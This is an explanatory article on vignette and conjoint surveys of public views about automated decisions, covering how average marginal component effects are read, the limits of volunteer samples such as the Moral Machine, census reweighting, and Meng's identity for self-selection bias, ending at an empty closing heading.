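# Scenario surveys of public judgement about automated decisions: hypothetical stakes, volunteer samples and the limits of generalising

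## What scenario studies are and what they are asked to show

A scenario study, or vignette study, is a survey in which people read a short description of an imagined case and judge it. Sociologists took up the method in the 1970s for questions such as what counts as a just wage. Researchers now also use it to learn what the public thinks of automated decisions, such as those made by a self-driving car that cannot save everyone or an algorithm that ranks job applicants. The answers show only how those respondents judged the case they read. Regulators and designers usually want to know what a whole population would accept from a real system, and much of the dispute about the method concerns how far the answers support such conclusions.

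### A recent example

For *People can change, and patterns can be broken*, Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026) recruited 777 people in the United States between April and August 2025 through Prolific, a website whose members take part in studies for pay. Each participant read about one of four imagined cases: an insurer setting premiums, a technology firm hiring a software engineer, a bank setting mortgage rates, or a prison sentence that depended on the risk of re-offending. Participants first rated how acceptable it would be for an employee to make the assessment, and then for an AI. In the hiring case, 75.8% rated the employee positively and 44.3% rated the AI positively. In the insurance case, the figures were 49% and 48%.

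Participants then considered trade-offs. In one set of questions, the AI favoured brunettes, and its developer could correct this only by making the system worse in another way. In some of these questions, the correction made the AI less accurate. Participants imagined themselves as the applicant and picked one of four settings, which ranged from an AI that strongly favours brunettes but is otherwise correct to one that does not favour them but gives highly incorrect results. In every case, a majority picked one of the two most accurate settings (80% for prison sentences, 68% for hiring). In other questions, the correction leaked private information or made the system easier for employees to tamper with.

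The authors acknowledge several limits. Their participants are Western and comparatively well educated, and people may misread a scenario or give the answer that makes them look good. The authors chose the word "favoring" because it sounds milder than the alternatives, and they accept that another wording might have drawn different answers. They also concede that an imagined case may lack the emotional weight of a real one, and that recruiting through Prolific excluded some experiences. The method has other limits. After a pilot, the authors removed the neutral option from the trade-off questions, so a participant who found all four settings unacceptable could only skip the question. The age bands they report stop at 65, and 12% of participants worked in machine learning.

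The scenarios themselves also make the results hard to interpret. When removing bias meant that the company might discover a private fact about an applicant, 76% of participants in the hiring case chose fairness over privacy, while 60% in the mortgage case chose privacy. But the private fact was a criminal record in the hiring case and membership of a minority group in the mortgage case. People may have answered differently because hiring differs from lending, or because they think an employer ought to know about a criminal record. Some of the written comments suggest the second explanation, but it is impossible to tell from the percentages because both details changed at once.

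### Varying the details at random

The standard remedy is a factorial vignette, a scenario whose details vary at random so that researchers can estimate the effect of each detail on judgement separately. *Governing algorithmic decisions* (Waldman and Martin, 2022) used a template in which a computer program made one of five public decisions, ranging from which potholes to fix to which prisoners to parole. The program used either data gathered for the purpose or data from people's online browsing, and it was wrong in 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50% of cases. The organisation in charge either hired a professional to oversee the program, notified citizens that a program made the decision, or did neither.

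That makes 5 × 2 × 5 × 3 = 150 possible vignettes, far too many for one person. *Experimental Vignette Studies in Survey Research* (Atzmüller and Steiner, 2010) explains that this is normal, so each respondent gets only a subset. Waldman and Martin gave each respondent 30 and asked them to rate, on a slider from −100 to +100, how far they agreed that the decision was legitimate. Because the details were combined at random, the overseer appeared about as often with a 10% error rate as with a 50% one, so any difference in average ratings between programs with an overseer and programs with only notification is due to the overseer. That difference was about 11 points. Each additional ten percentage points of error lowered ratings by about the same amount, so for these respondents a human overseer offset roughly ten percentage points of extra error. Martin and Waldman also ran nine similar surveys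 on decisions by companies. *Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?* (2022) reports that an appeal process made bad outcomes more acceptable but did not make up for deciding by race or by the day of the week.

In a conjoint experiment, people choose between or rate options that differ on several randomised attributes at once. Hannan, Chen and Joseph, in *Who Gets What, According to Whom?* (2021), showed 747 American workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, ten pairs of imaginary people. Each person had eight randomly drawn attributes, including age, race, occupation and criminal history, with 25,920 possible combinations. Respondents decided which person in each pair should receive a service, or lose one. The services ranged from help with college tuition to a life-saving COVID-19 treatment. This was a forced choice, meaning that respondents could not reject both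 people or treat them alike. Hannan and colleagues list this as a limitation, since a respondent may feel much the same about both.

Researchers accept this artificiality partly because it gives them control over the details. Scenario studies are also cheap. Bosri and colleagues paid participants $3 each for about fifteen minutes, or roughly $2,300 for all 777, and a single conjoint experiment can test many hypotheses together. Scenarios also let researchers study situations they could not stage. A parole board would not get half its decisions wrong for a study, and a hospital would not let survey respondents take a ventilator from a patient, as some of Hannan and colleagues' respondents did in a hypothetical case. A scenario can even describe a system that no one has yet built.

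### What an average effect means

*Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis* (Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto, 2014) defined the average marginal component effect (AMCE), now the usual summary of a conjoint experiment. It is the average change in the chance that people choose an option when one of its attributes changes, taken over all the other attributes. In the paper's election example, the change is the chance that voters pick a rich candidate over a particular opponent, minus the chance that they pick a poor but otherwise identical candidate over the same opponent. The AMCE is the average of these differences over all combinations of the other attributes.

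In an invented example, eight people each choose between a proposed hiring algorithm and a rival that is always the same. The proposed algorithm varies in two attributes: whether a person reviews its rejections and how many applicants out of 100 it misjudges.

| Choice | Human review | Errors per 100 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 5 | chosen |
| 2 | yes | 5 | chosen |
| 3 | yes | 20 | chosen |
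| 4 | yes | 20 | rejected |
| 5 | no | 5 | chosen |
| 6 | no | 5 | chosen |
| 7 | no | 20 | rejected |
| 8 | no | 20 | rejected |

At 5 errors people chose the algorithm every time, so review made no difference. At 20 errors they chose one of the two reviewed algorithms and neither of the unreviewed ones, a difference of 0.5. With equal weight on the two error rates:

AMCE of review = ½ × (1 − 1) + ½ × (0.5 − 0) = 0.25

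On average, then, review raises the chance of being the preferred system by 25 percentage points. (In a full conjoint experiment the rival's attributes vary too, and the average runs over those as well.)

The AMCE depends on the weights, which tend to get too little attention. If nine out of ten real hiring algorithms made only 5 errors, the appropriate weights would be 0.9 and 0.1, and the AMCE would fall to 5 points even though respondents' judgements had not changed. Hainmueller and colleagues point out that analysts can choose weights that match the real world, but that the right weights are not always clear.

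Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik (2022) showed in *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?* that an AMCE can have the opposite sign to the majority's preference, even when every respondent is perfectly rational. A positive AMCE therefore doesn't mean that most people want a feature. Suppose three of five people choose the system with fewer errors and, if errors are equal, the one without review because it is quicker. The other two choose the system with review and compare errors only if the systems are the same on review. Each system faces a rival that is equally likely to have any of the four combinations of error rate and review, and people choose at random between identical systems. For the three, review matters only when error rates are equal, and adding it lowers their chance of choosing a system by 25 points. For the two, review decides far more comparisons,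 and adding it raises the chance by 50 points. The AMCE is (3 × −25 + 2 × 50) / 5 = +5 points in favour of review, although three of the five people would rather do without it. This happens because the AMCE depends on both how many people hold a preference and how much that preference governs their choices.

### Who answers

A voluntary-response sample consists of people who found the study and chose to take part. A famous example is the Moral Machine, a website where visitors judged dilemmas for self-driving cars. Its sample leaves out people who never heard of the site or have no interest in such dilemmas, and attracting more visitors does not necessarily add them.

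An opt-in panel, such as Prolific or Mechanical Turk, is a pool of people who signed up to answer surveys, usually for pay. It leaves out everyone who does not do paid tasks online, including most older people. Of the 599 respondents in Waldman and Martin's two surveys, 16 were 65 or over. Hannan and colleagues' respondents had a median age of 35, with 58% on the Democratic side and 31% on the Republican. The study admitted only workers who had already completed more than 1,000 tasks, so they were experienced survey-takers.

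Researchers fill a quota sample, usually from an opt-in panel, until it matches the population on a few traits such as age and sex. But the seventy-year-olds in the sample are people who answer online surveys for money, and they may differ from others their age in their ease with computers, which matters when the survey is about automated decisions. Post-stratification reweights the answers afterwards so that each group counts in proportion to its share of the population. It has the same weakness, because it assumes that the few members of a group who answered are like the many who did not.

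In a probability sample, every member of the population has a known, non-zero chance of being invited. The sample misses people who decline and people who are not on the sampling list, which often omits prisoners and people without a fixed address. Probability samples are the best basis for statements about a population, but they do not guarantee careful answers. Waldman and Martin cite a comparison in which researchers discarded 16% of a nationally representative sample for clicking through without really judging the vignettes, versus 2% of a Mechanical Turk sample.

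### From answers to conclusions

A study has internal validity if it establishes that a change in some detail caused the change in judgement among the people who took part. Researchers establish this mostly by varying the details at random. A conjoint experiment also requires a few other conditions, such as that earlier pairs do not affect the answers to later ones, and researchers can check this. In an experiment on admitting immigrants to the United States, Hainmueller and colleagues found that the penalty for needing an interpreter stayed between 13 and 19 percentage points in all five rounds of choices.

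External validity is how far a result holds for people, situations, questions and times other than those studied. Petzold (2022), in *Factorial Survey Experiments in the Sociology of Education*, also discusses construct validity, which is whether a question measures what the researcher means it to. For example, Bosri and colleagues used a bias towards brunettes to avoid stirring up existing stereotypes. This was a sensible precaution, but it leaves open whether someone who tolerates that bias would tolerate one towards men.

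Waldman and Martin defend their sample by saying that they never set out to describe the American public. They wanted to know whether one thing affects another, such as whether oversight raises perceived legitimacy, and they argue that such relationships can generalise even when percentages do not. This argument holds as long as the effect is similar in different sorts of people, but sometimes it isn't. Hannan and colleagues found Democrats more inclined than Republicans to take a person's upbringing into account. In a sample with so many Democrats, the average effect of upbringing will be larger than in the country as a whole.

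To get from a scenario study to a conclusion about a real system, a researcher has to take up to three steps:

1. **From the respondents to a population.** The people who answered must resemble those who did not, at least in whatever shapes their judgement.
2. **From the imagined case to a real one.** The obstacle is hypothetical bias, the difference between what people say about an imagined choice and what they do when the choice has consequences.
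3. **From the general public to the affected population.** These are the people about whom a system decides, or who bear the results of its decisions. They may be a small part of the public, with views that an average hides.

Bosri and colleagues' study shows how hard it is to generalise to the people affected by automated decisions, even for researchers who care about doing so. They describe their participants as people with experience of such decisions, or with ties to people who have it, but they do not know which participants had been through any of the four situations. They found that members of minority groups were less accepting of an AI in the prison case, but the evidence is weak (p = 0.045). Three traits, two kinds of decision-maker and four cases make 24 comparisons, so about one such difference would be expected by chance at the usual 5% threshold.

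A study can manage one of these steps and fail another. Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto, in *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior* (2015), compared survey answers about imaginary immigrants with real referendums in which residents of Swiss municipalities voted on individual citizenship applications. When respondents judged two immigrants side by side, the estimated effects of the immigrants' attributes were on average within 2 percentage points of the effects in the real votes. This strongly supports the step from imagined to real decisions, at least for decisions of this kind. Hannan and colleagues cite the result in support of their own method, although voting on citizenship is quite different from allocating a ventilator. The Swiss comparison provides no evidence about the views of the people affected, such as whether applicants think country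 of origin should count, because both the survey and the referendums recorded only other people's judgements of them.

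## The Moral Machine: a worldwide study of volunteers

Visitors to the Moral Machine website decide whom a self-driving car should spare when its brakes fail and somebody has to die. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) launched the site on 23 June 2016. By December 2017, people in 233 countries and territories had made 39.61 million decisions, which Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) analysed in *The Moral Machine experiment*. Researchers still use the results as the human standard for testing language models, as in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026). All the participants chose to visit the site, so the study is a good case for examining whether volunteers' answers can be generalised to a population.

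### How the website works

A visitor to the Moral Machine sees two pictures of the same accident, one in which the car stays on course and one in which it swerves. A written description appears only if the visitor asks for it. Each outcome kills one group of characters and spares another, and the visitor clicks on the one they think the car should choose. In one example, staying on course kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal, while swerving kills the passengers: a man, a woman and a boy. Every dilemma is a forced choice, which later became a point of dispute.

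Each group contains one to five characters, drawn from a set of twenty that includes a baby in a stroller, a pregnant woman, a doctor, an athlete, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat. Each session has 13 dilemmas. Twelve of them test six factors, with two dilemmas for each: humans or pets, more or fewer characters, young or old, fit or large, higher or lower social status, and women or men. Each of these twelve also varies three more factors at random: which group dies if the car stays on course, whether the car's passengers or only pedestrians are at risk, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. The thirteenth is entirely random.

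In their supplement, Awad and colleagues count the possible scenarios:

| Factor tested | Distinct pairs of groups |
|---|---|
| More or fewer characters | 1,168,629 |
| Humans or pets | 193,038 |
| Social status | 58,547 |
| Women or men | 791 |
| Young or old | 461 |
| Fit or large | 461 |
| Total | 1,421,927 |

The three additional factors have two, three and three settings, so there are 1,421,927 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 25,594,686 possible scenarios. Four-fifths of these concern the number of characters, and only 8,298 (461 × 18) concern age. Visitors nevertheless judged age as often as number, because each session contained two dilemmas of each kind.

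How the site builds the groups affects what the results mean. In an age dilemma, each character on one side faces an older character of the same sex on the other. The pair may be a child and an adult, an adult and an elderly person, or a child and an elderly person, so "young" means "younger". In a number dilemma, the larger group is a copy of the smaller one with extra characters added. So none of the twelve structured dilemmas makes volunteers choose between two elderly people and one child. For social status, the researchers analysed only the dilemmas with homeless people and executives, leaving out those with criminals, doctors or pregnant women.

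The scenarios also assume that the car always identifies correctly who is a child and who is an executive, and that the group it hits always dies. Awad and colleagues call these assumptions technologically unrealistic but say they needed them to keep the project manageable.

### What visitors preferred

The three strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more characters over fewer, and the young over the old. The remaining preferences, in descending order, were for sparing people who crossed legally, people of higher status, the fit, women, and pedestrians over passengers, and for staying on course. Awad and colleagues show most of the average marginal component effects (AMCEs) only as bars on a chart, but give numbers for two, 0.49 for age and 0.06 for staying on course.

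"The Moral Machine Experiment" also used the entirely random dilemmas to compare individual characters with an ordinary adult. Visitors were most inclined to spare the baby, the girl, the boy and the pregnant woman, in that order. They were least inclined to spare the cat, and they spared the criminal less readily than the dog. Replacing an adult with a girl raised the chance of being spared by 0.15, much less than the 0.49 found in the age dilemmas. In an age dilemma the two groups differ only in age (apart from the three factors that always vary), whereas in a random dilemma the girl may be weighed against five people.

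### What 0.49 means

An AMCE is a difference between two chances, so it takes some arithmetic to turn 0.49 into a share of decisions. In an age dilemma, a younger group always faces an older one and the visitor spares exactly one of them. So:

P(younger group spared) + P(older group spared) = 1

P(younger group spared) − P(older group spared) = 0.49

Adding the two lines gives 2 × P(younger group spared) = 1.49, so visitors spared the younger group in about 74.5% of age dilemmas. The raw share may differ slightly because the researchers weighted the answers so that each crossing signal counted equally. Reading 0.49 as the share itself would wrongly suggest that visitors were almost evenly split.

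Even 74.5% is a share of decisions, and it does not tell us how many people favour the young. Suppose that some visitors always spare the younger group, some always spare the older group, and the rest ignore age. The rest decide on other grounds, such as who is crossing legally. Because the site varies those details independently of age, these visitors spare the younger group half the time. They add equally to both chances and cancel out, which leaves:

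AMCE = share who always spare the younger − share who always spare the older

Any two shares that are 49 percentage points apart will therefore give the published result:

| Always spare the younger | Always spare the older | Ignore age | Younger group spared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49% | 0% | 51% | 49 + 25.5 = 74.5% |
| 60% | 11% | 29% | 60 + 14.5 = 74.5% |
| 74.5% | 25.5% | 0% | 74.5% |

A regulator would want to know which of these is closest to the truth. In the first row, nobody wants cars to favour the old, but most people do not care about age. In the last row, three-quarters of people want cars to favour the young and a quarter want the opposite. It may also be that everyone tends to favour the young, but not when, for example, the younger group is crossing illegally.

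The individual answers might show which row is true, although the average cannot. Each session includes two age dilemmas. If the first row were true, about a quarter of visitors (half of the 51% who ignore age) would spare the younger group once and the older group once, whereas nobody would if the last row were true. Awad and colleagues published the individual decisions under anonymous IDs, so other researchers can count the visitors who did this.

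The figure also depends on which groups face each other. Late in the project, the researchers added a small number of dilemmas in which similar groups were at risk, such as young people on both sides, but left these out of the main results. They say that including them with equal weight would have halved the effects of age, sex, fitness, status and species. When both groups are young, one of them dies whatever the visitor thinks about age, so a young group survives 50% of the time. Averaging this with the 74.5% survival rate against an old group gives 62.25% for the young. The same calculation gives 37.75% for the old. The difference is about 0.245, half the published AMCE.

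### Three clusters of countries

Awad and colleagues also calculated the nine AMCEs separately for each of the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents. They rescaled them so that each factor counted equally in the comparison, and then grouped the countries with an algorithm that repeatedly merges the most similar ones. It produced three large clusters:

- The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe.
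- The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia.
- The Southern cluster consists of Latin America together with France and some places with French ties.

The preferences for sparing the young and people of higher status were much weaker in the Eastern cluster and much stronger in the Southern one. Southern countries also had a weaker preference for sparing humans over pets and stronger preferences for sparing women and fit people. The clusters hardly differed on whether to spare pedestrians or passengers, or people crossing legally or illegally.

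These are differences of degree, which the project's online map makes easy to miss because it gives the country with the weakest preference a score of 0 and the country with the strongest a score of 1. As Ng and Kasneci (2026) explain in *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients*, every country on the map favoured sparing more people, so Japan's score of 0 means that its preference was the weakest of 117, not that it was indifferent. All 117 countries also favoured sparing the young and people of higher status.

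The clusters only partly match familiar cultural regions. The researchers split the countries into nine clusters and compared them with the nine groups on the Inglehart–Welzel map, which sorts countries by their answers to surveys about values. When they paired each cluster with a different cultural group to get the most overlap, 54% of the countries fell in the matching group. That is much better than any of 1,000 random groupings, but the clusters still contain many odd combinations. One includes Vietnam and Tunisia with the United Kingdom and the United States, and another includes Brazil with Poland and Russia.

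### Who took part

The researchers recruited volunteers through a website rather than drawing a sample. *Inside the Moral Machine*, by Awad and Dsouza, describes the survey as "engineered to encourage sharing, and modeled on personality quizzes". After 13 dilemmas, visitors see which character they spared most and how their priorities compare with other people's, and they can share the result with friends. The site crashed within thirty minutes of its launch. It later reached the front page of Reddit twice, spread on Japanese Twitter and the Russian network VK, and attracted fans of YouTube stars who filmed themselves playing it.

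In *Engaging people in this discussion will increase trust*, an interview about six years after the launch, Awad said that some design decisions were "not ideal for a scientific experiment" but helped the team reach more people. The team wanted to know as much as possible about the participants but had to keep the questions to a minimum.

People dropped out at every stage. In December 2017, the website of MIT's Knight Science Journalism programme quoted Awad as saying that four million users had visited the Moral Machine site and three million had completed the task (KSJ, 2017). The published article reports 2.3 million users and 2.86 million completed sessions, so the "three million" were probably sessions. The optional survey about age, sex, education, income, politics and religion opened in October 2016, almost four months after the site launched. The analysis of personal characteristics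 uses the 492,921 people who completed this survey, about 21% of users.

Most of the users who gave demographic information were male, had been to college and were in their 20s or 30s. Only 27% were women. Nobody knows whether the other users were similar. The researchers inferred each user's country from the internet address of their computer or phone, which Ng and Kasneci list as a possible source of error.

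### Testing the researchers' defence

Awad and colleagues acknowledge that their sample is self-selected, but they give several reasons to trust the results. A precise estimate does little to address self-selection. The standard error of the age effect is 0.0008, so the 95% confidence interval is about 0.488 to 0.492. That interval only accounts for chance variation among people who visit the site, and it would be just as narrow if their views were quite different from everyone else's.

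The effects kept the same direction and order whether the researchers used all the data, only each user's first complete session, or only sessions followed by the survey. The main results average over decisions, so a person who played ten sessions counts ten times as much as a person who played one. Using only first sessions removes this imbalance, along with answers people gave after seeing how they compared with others. Using only sessions followed by the survey helps check whether the minority who filled it in had unusual views. If they had been much keener on saving children than other users, the comparison would have shown it. The comparison does not show that the other users had the same mix of age, sex and education, and none of the three sets of data includes people who never visited the site.

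#### Reweighting to the census

The researchers' most direct test of the sample was to reweight the American survey-takers to match the population of the United States (post-stratification). They used census data with 15 million records and divided people into six age groups, two sexes, five income bands and five levels of education, which makes 6 × 2 × 5 × 5 = 300 cells. The Moral Machine had respondents in 280 of them. The empty cells held less than 4% of the census sample, and the researchers dropped them. Each remaining cell received a weight:

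weight = cell's share of the census sample ÷ cell's share of the Moral Machine sample

For example, if young male graduates with high incomes made up 6% of respondents but 2% of the population, each of their answers would be given a weight of one third. If poor women in their late sixties made up 0.1% of respondents but 2% of the population, each of their answers would be given a weight of twenty.

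The effects kept the same direction and order, except for the preference for pedestrians over passengers, which was the second smallest of the nine. The five strongest changed only slightly in size. This is good evidence that the main American results are not simply due to too many young men in the sample.

Reweighting would also change the results little if the groups mostly agreed, because it can change an average only when groups have different views. None of the six characteristics in the survey split respondents into groups with opposite preferences. Men and women both favoured sparing women, for instance, though women did so more strongly. *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) reused these results and found the largest differences between older and younger respondents and between men and women. The Moral Machine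 researchers' adjustments included age and sex, so they covered the traits on which respondents differed most.

Post-stratification assumes that participants think like the non-participants in their cell, which Awad and colleagues call "a strong assumption". Suppose that one American in ten, in every cell, would visit a website about fatal accidents, and that these people spare the younger group 74.5% of the time, while everyone else would do so 60% of the time. The true share for the country is then 0.1 × 74.5 + 0.9 × 60 = 61.45%, and the true AMCE is about 0.23. But the sample contains only people who visit the site, so every cell gives 74.5%, and no set of weights can bring the AMCE below 0.49. These numbers are invented, and the real gap between visitors and everyone else may be tiny, but reweighting would give the same result whether it was large or small.

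The researchers could adjust only for traits that appear in both sets of data. This ruled out politics and religion, which the website's survey asked about but the census data did not include. The survey's demographic questions did not cover whether people drove, mostly walked or had ever been injured in a road accident, all of which could plausibly affect a judgement about passengers and pedestrians. The analysis also left out respondents who gave their education as vocational training or "other". It covered only one country, and the researchers note that a similar check on the worldwide results would mean repeating it for the other 129.

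#### Correlations between countries

Awad and colleagues argue that country-level correlations also "provide support for the external validity of the platform". The more individualistic a country's culture, according to a standard index, the more its visitors favoured sparing the greater number. The rank correlation was 0.5 across 87 countries, where 1 means the two rankings agree perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated. Visitors from countries with a stronger rule of law were harder on pedestrians who crossed illegally (0.3, across 122 countries). Visitors from more unequal countries more strongly favoured people of higher status (0.41, across 98). The more a country's culture differed from that of the United States, the more its visitors' choices differed from American ones (0.49, across 72).

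The country averages correlate with measures that other researchers had collected for other purposes. This does rule out the possibility that most visitors clicked at random or misread the pictures, since the averages would then be mostly noise and would not show these correlations.

But a correlation doesn't show whether the averages are right. If volunteers in every country favoured the young more than their compatriots did, and by the same amount, every country's AMCE would be too high but the correlation with individualism would be unchanged. This error is quite possible if the site attracted the same sort of person everywhere.

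Selection could even create a correlation between inequality and a preference for higher-status characters. In their supplement, Awad and colleagues suggest that visitors from unequal countries may favour these characters because high-status people are overrepresented in the sample, especially in those countries. If so, the correlation partly reflects who visited the site and should not count as evidence that the visitors represent their countries. In the main article, they offer other explanations that also fit the correlation, such as that people who live with inequality come to accept it.

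#### Early adopters

The last argument is that visitors to the site may resemble the population that matters, the internet-connected, "tech-savvy" people who are interested in driverless cars and likely to use them first. If so, the shortage of women and older people would be less of a problem, because early buyers may also be mostly young men.

The argument is plausible, but the researchers did not test it. They concede that it would be hard to confirm that 28% of this population are women, as the sample would imply. Their survey included four questions about attitudes to machine intelligence, which might have helped to test the argument, but they did not use the answers. How people found the site also weakens the argument somewhat, since a teenager who follows a YouTube star's link may have no interest in buying a car.

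Even if the volunteers resemble likely buyers of self-driving cars, their answers would show only what those buyers prefer. The researchers set out to measure what society expects of the cars, and society includes many pedestrians who will never own one.

Awad and colleagues describe the preferences for sparing humans, more lives and young lives as possible "building blocks" for discussions of machine ethics, but warn that "policymakers should not embrace our data as the final word on societal preferences". They add that public preferences need not be the main basis for ethical policy. Awad and Dsouza say the team never proposed to train real cars on the data and only wanted to start a conversation about what people expect of such cars.

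## Why a very large sample of volunteers can still be wrong

A larger sample reduces error from chance, but not the error that arises when people with one opinion are more likely to take part than people with another. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, compares a survey to tasting soup, where a spoonful is enough for a pot of any size if the soup has been stirred. A sample of volunteers is more like several litres from the top of an unstirred pot. Meng also derived a formula for how far off such a sample will be.

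### Meng's identity

Suppose n people out of a population of N answer a survey about whether they approve of an automated decision. The share of the population in the sample is f = n/N. Every person in the population, asked or not, has an answer G, which is 1 if they approve and 0 if they don't. Each person also has a marker R, which is 1 if they take part and 0 if they don't.

Multiplying G by R removes everyone who did not take part. The share of participants who approve is therefore the average of R × G divided by the average of R, with both averages taken over the whole population. The survey's error is the difference between that share and the true one:

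error = (average of RG ÷ average of R) − average of G

error = (average of RG − average of R × average of G) ÷ average of R

The part in brackets in the second line is the covariance of R and G, which is positive if people who approve are more likely to take part. A covariance always equals the correlation between two quantities times their standard deviations, which measure how spread out they are. Since R is 1 for a share f of people and 0 for the rest, its average is f and its standard deviation is √(f(1−f)). Writing ρ for the correlation and σ for the standard deviation of the answers gives:

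error = ρ × √(f(1−f)) × σ ÷ f = ρ × √((1−f)/f) × σ

For example, suppose five of the ten people in a village approve of an algorithm. Four people answer a survey and three of them approve, so the survey gives 75% instead of 50%, an error of 0.25. Three of the ten villagers both answer and approve, so the covariance between answering and approving is 0.3 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.1. Dividing this by the two standard deviations, 0.49 and 0.5, gives a correlation of 0.41. The identity then gives 0.41 × √(0.6/0.4) × 0.5 = 0.25, which matches the error.

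The identity is algebraic, so it holds for any sample, however people came to be in it. Meng assumes only that the recorded answers are true. For a yes-or-no question, σ is at most 0.5, and n and N are usually known, at least roughly. The remaining term is ρ, the correlation between taking part and the answer. In a simple random sample, ρ is zero on average and its typical size is about 1/√N, or about 0.00006 in a country of 250 million adults. When people choose whether to take part, the correlation can be larger.

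### How many random respondents the volunteers are worth

A simple random sample of m people from a large population has an average squared error of about σ²/m. Squaring Meng's identity gives the squared error of the volunteer sample, ρ² × (1−f)/f × σ². Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective sample size, the number of randomly chosen people who would on average be as accurate as the volunteers:

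effective sample size ≈ f/(1−f) ÷ ρ²

The largest national sample in the Moral Machine study had 448,125 people. In an imagined country of 250 million adults, that many volunteers would make f equal to 0.0018. If the correlation were 0.005, the effective sample size would be 0.0018 ÷ 0.000025 = 72. On a question that divides the country evenly, 55.9% of the volunteers would approve instead of 50%. The usual formula for a 95% margin of error, which allows only for chance, would give ±0.15 points, so the true figure would fall far outside the reported range.

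A correlation of 0.005 looks negligible mainly because hardly anyone takes part. In the imagined country, it means that about 20 in every 10,000 people who approve take part, compared with 16 in every 10,000 who don't approve. The table gives the same comparison for other correlations, again with opinion evenly divided.

| Correlation | How much likelier people who approve are to take part | Error | Effective sample size |
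|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 2% | 0.6 points | about 7,200 |
| 0.001 | 5% | 1.2 points | about 1,800 |
| 0.005 | 27% | 5.9 points | 72 |
| 0.01 | 62% | 11.8 points | 18 |

Nobody knows which row, if any, describes the Moral Machine. Meng explains that a sample's correlation cannot be calculated from the sample itself, because the sample includes nobody who didn't take part. If it could, researchers could work out the error and subtract it.

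Meng also concludes more generally that, if the correlation stays fixed, the error of a volunteer sample relative to that of a random sample of the same size grows with the square root of the population (the "Law of Large Populations"). The mathematics is correct, but a fixed correlation isn't always the natural assumption. If people who approve are instead always 27% likelier to take part, and volunteers are a small share of the population, 55.9% of volunteers will approve whether there are 4,000 or 400,000 of them, whatever the country's size. Recruiting more of the same kind of volunteer then doesn't reduce the error.

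Sample size does help once the data cover a very large share of the population. Meng calculates that even records on half of all eligible American voters, about 115 million people, would be no more accurate than a random sample of 400 if the correlation between being in the data and the answer given were 0.05.

### What elections reveal about the correlation

Election results show how voters divided, so researchers can use them to calculate the correlation between supporting a candidate and being in a survey's sample. Meng did this for the 2016 presidential election, using a large national survey that drew most of its respondents from opt-in panels. The correlation for Donald Trump was about −0.005, which means that his supporters were less likely to be in the sample.

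Chooi (2026), in *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*, repeated the exercise for 2024 with 60,000 respondents to the same survey. The survey's organisers had matched them to the adult population on traits such as sex and race, but the correlation was still −0.0030 among those whom official records confirmed as voters. Chooi's effective sample sizes for individual states all fell between 12 and 22. Texas had 4,222 respondents and an effective size of 19, while Wyoming had 88 and an effective size of 17. These state figures include respondents who did not vote, so turnout accounts for some of the error.

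The polls make 0.005 a reasonable figure for an example, but they are not evidence that the Moral Machine's correlation was similar. People's reasons for avoiding political surveys may have little to do with their reasons for visiting a website about car accidents. The largest possible correlation also depends on how many people take part. In the imagined country, it could not exceed about 0.042 on an evenly divided question, even if every volunteer approved.

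Chooi used the correlations from 2016 to correct the 2024 poll, which reduced its typical error for Trump's share of the vote from 13 points to 5. Researchers who study moral judgements about machines cannot do the same, because no country has voted on whom a self-driving car should spare, so they have no result against which to measure a survey's error.

### Two huge surveys that overstated vaccination

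COVID-19 vaccination provided another benchmark because governments counted the doses. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three online surveys with the official share of American adults who had received a first dose.

| Survey | Answers | How it reached people | Error by mid-May 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | about 250,000 a week | Facebook's news feed | 17 points |
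| Census Household Pulse | about 75,000 a wave | text messages and emails | 14 points |
| Axios-Ipsos | about 1,000 a wave | a standing panel recruited by post | 4.2 points |

The official figure fell within the Axios-Ipsos survey's 95% confidence interval in 10 of its 11 waves. It fell outside the Household Pulse's interval in almost every wave, and the Facebook survey's intervals were too narrow to see on the researchers' chart. In April the Facebook survey's effective sample size was below 10. By Meng's identity, a correlation of only about 0.01 between whether people respond and what the survey measures is enough to produce a 17-point error in a sample as large as Facebook's.

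Facebook and the Census Bureau both chose at random whom to invite to the two large surveys, and self-selection began when people decided whether to answer. The Moral Machine had no such random step, so its sample had even less protection against self-selection. But vaccination status may have influenced who answered a pandemic survey more than views on sparing children influence who visits the Moral Machine website.

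Small samples can also be inaccurate. Bradley and colleagues looked at three other small or medium-sized surveys, and two of them also missed the official figure. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* compared 34 surveys in Germany with the official vaccination rate for people aged 18 to 59, and found significant errors in 29 of them and a median error of 9.8 points. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* reports that the larger of two surveys in India was again less accurate, with an average error of 37 points, compared with 14 for the other, which was about a tenth of its size.

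Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), who designed the Facebook survey, accept in *Big data, big problems* that it overstated vaccination. But they argue that they built it to detect trends and compare places, and that a steady bias does little harm to either use. If a survey is ten points too high in every state, it still ranks the states correctly. They calculated that even on 27 March, one of the survey's worst days, a random sample would have needed nearly 4,000 people to rank the states by vaccination rate as well as the survey did. An effective sample size of 10 or 20 therefore applies only to estimating the national rate.

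But Bradley and colleagues show that the bias grew from a few percentage points in January to 17 in May, so the survey also exaggerated how fast vaccination was rising. Its ranking of the states hardly matched the official one in March (a rank correlation of 0.31) but matched well in May (0.78). A comparison can be more accurate than the figures being compared, but only if their errors are about the same.

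### Levels and effects

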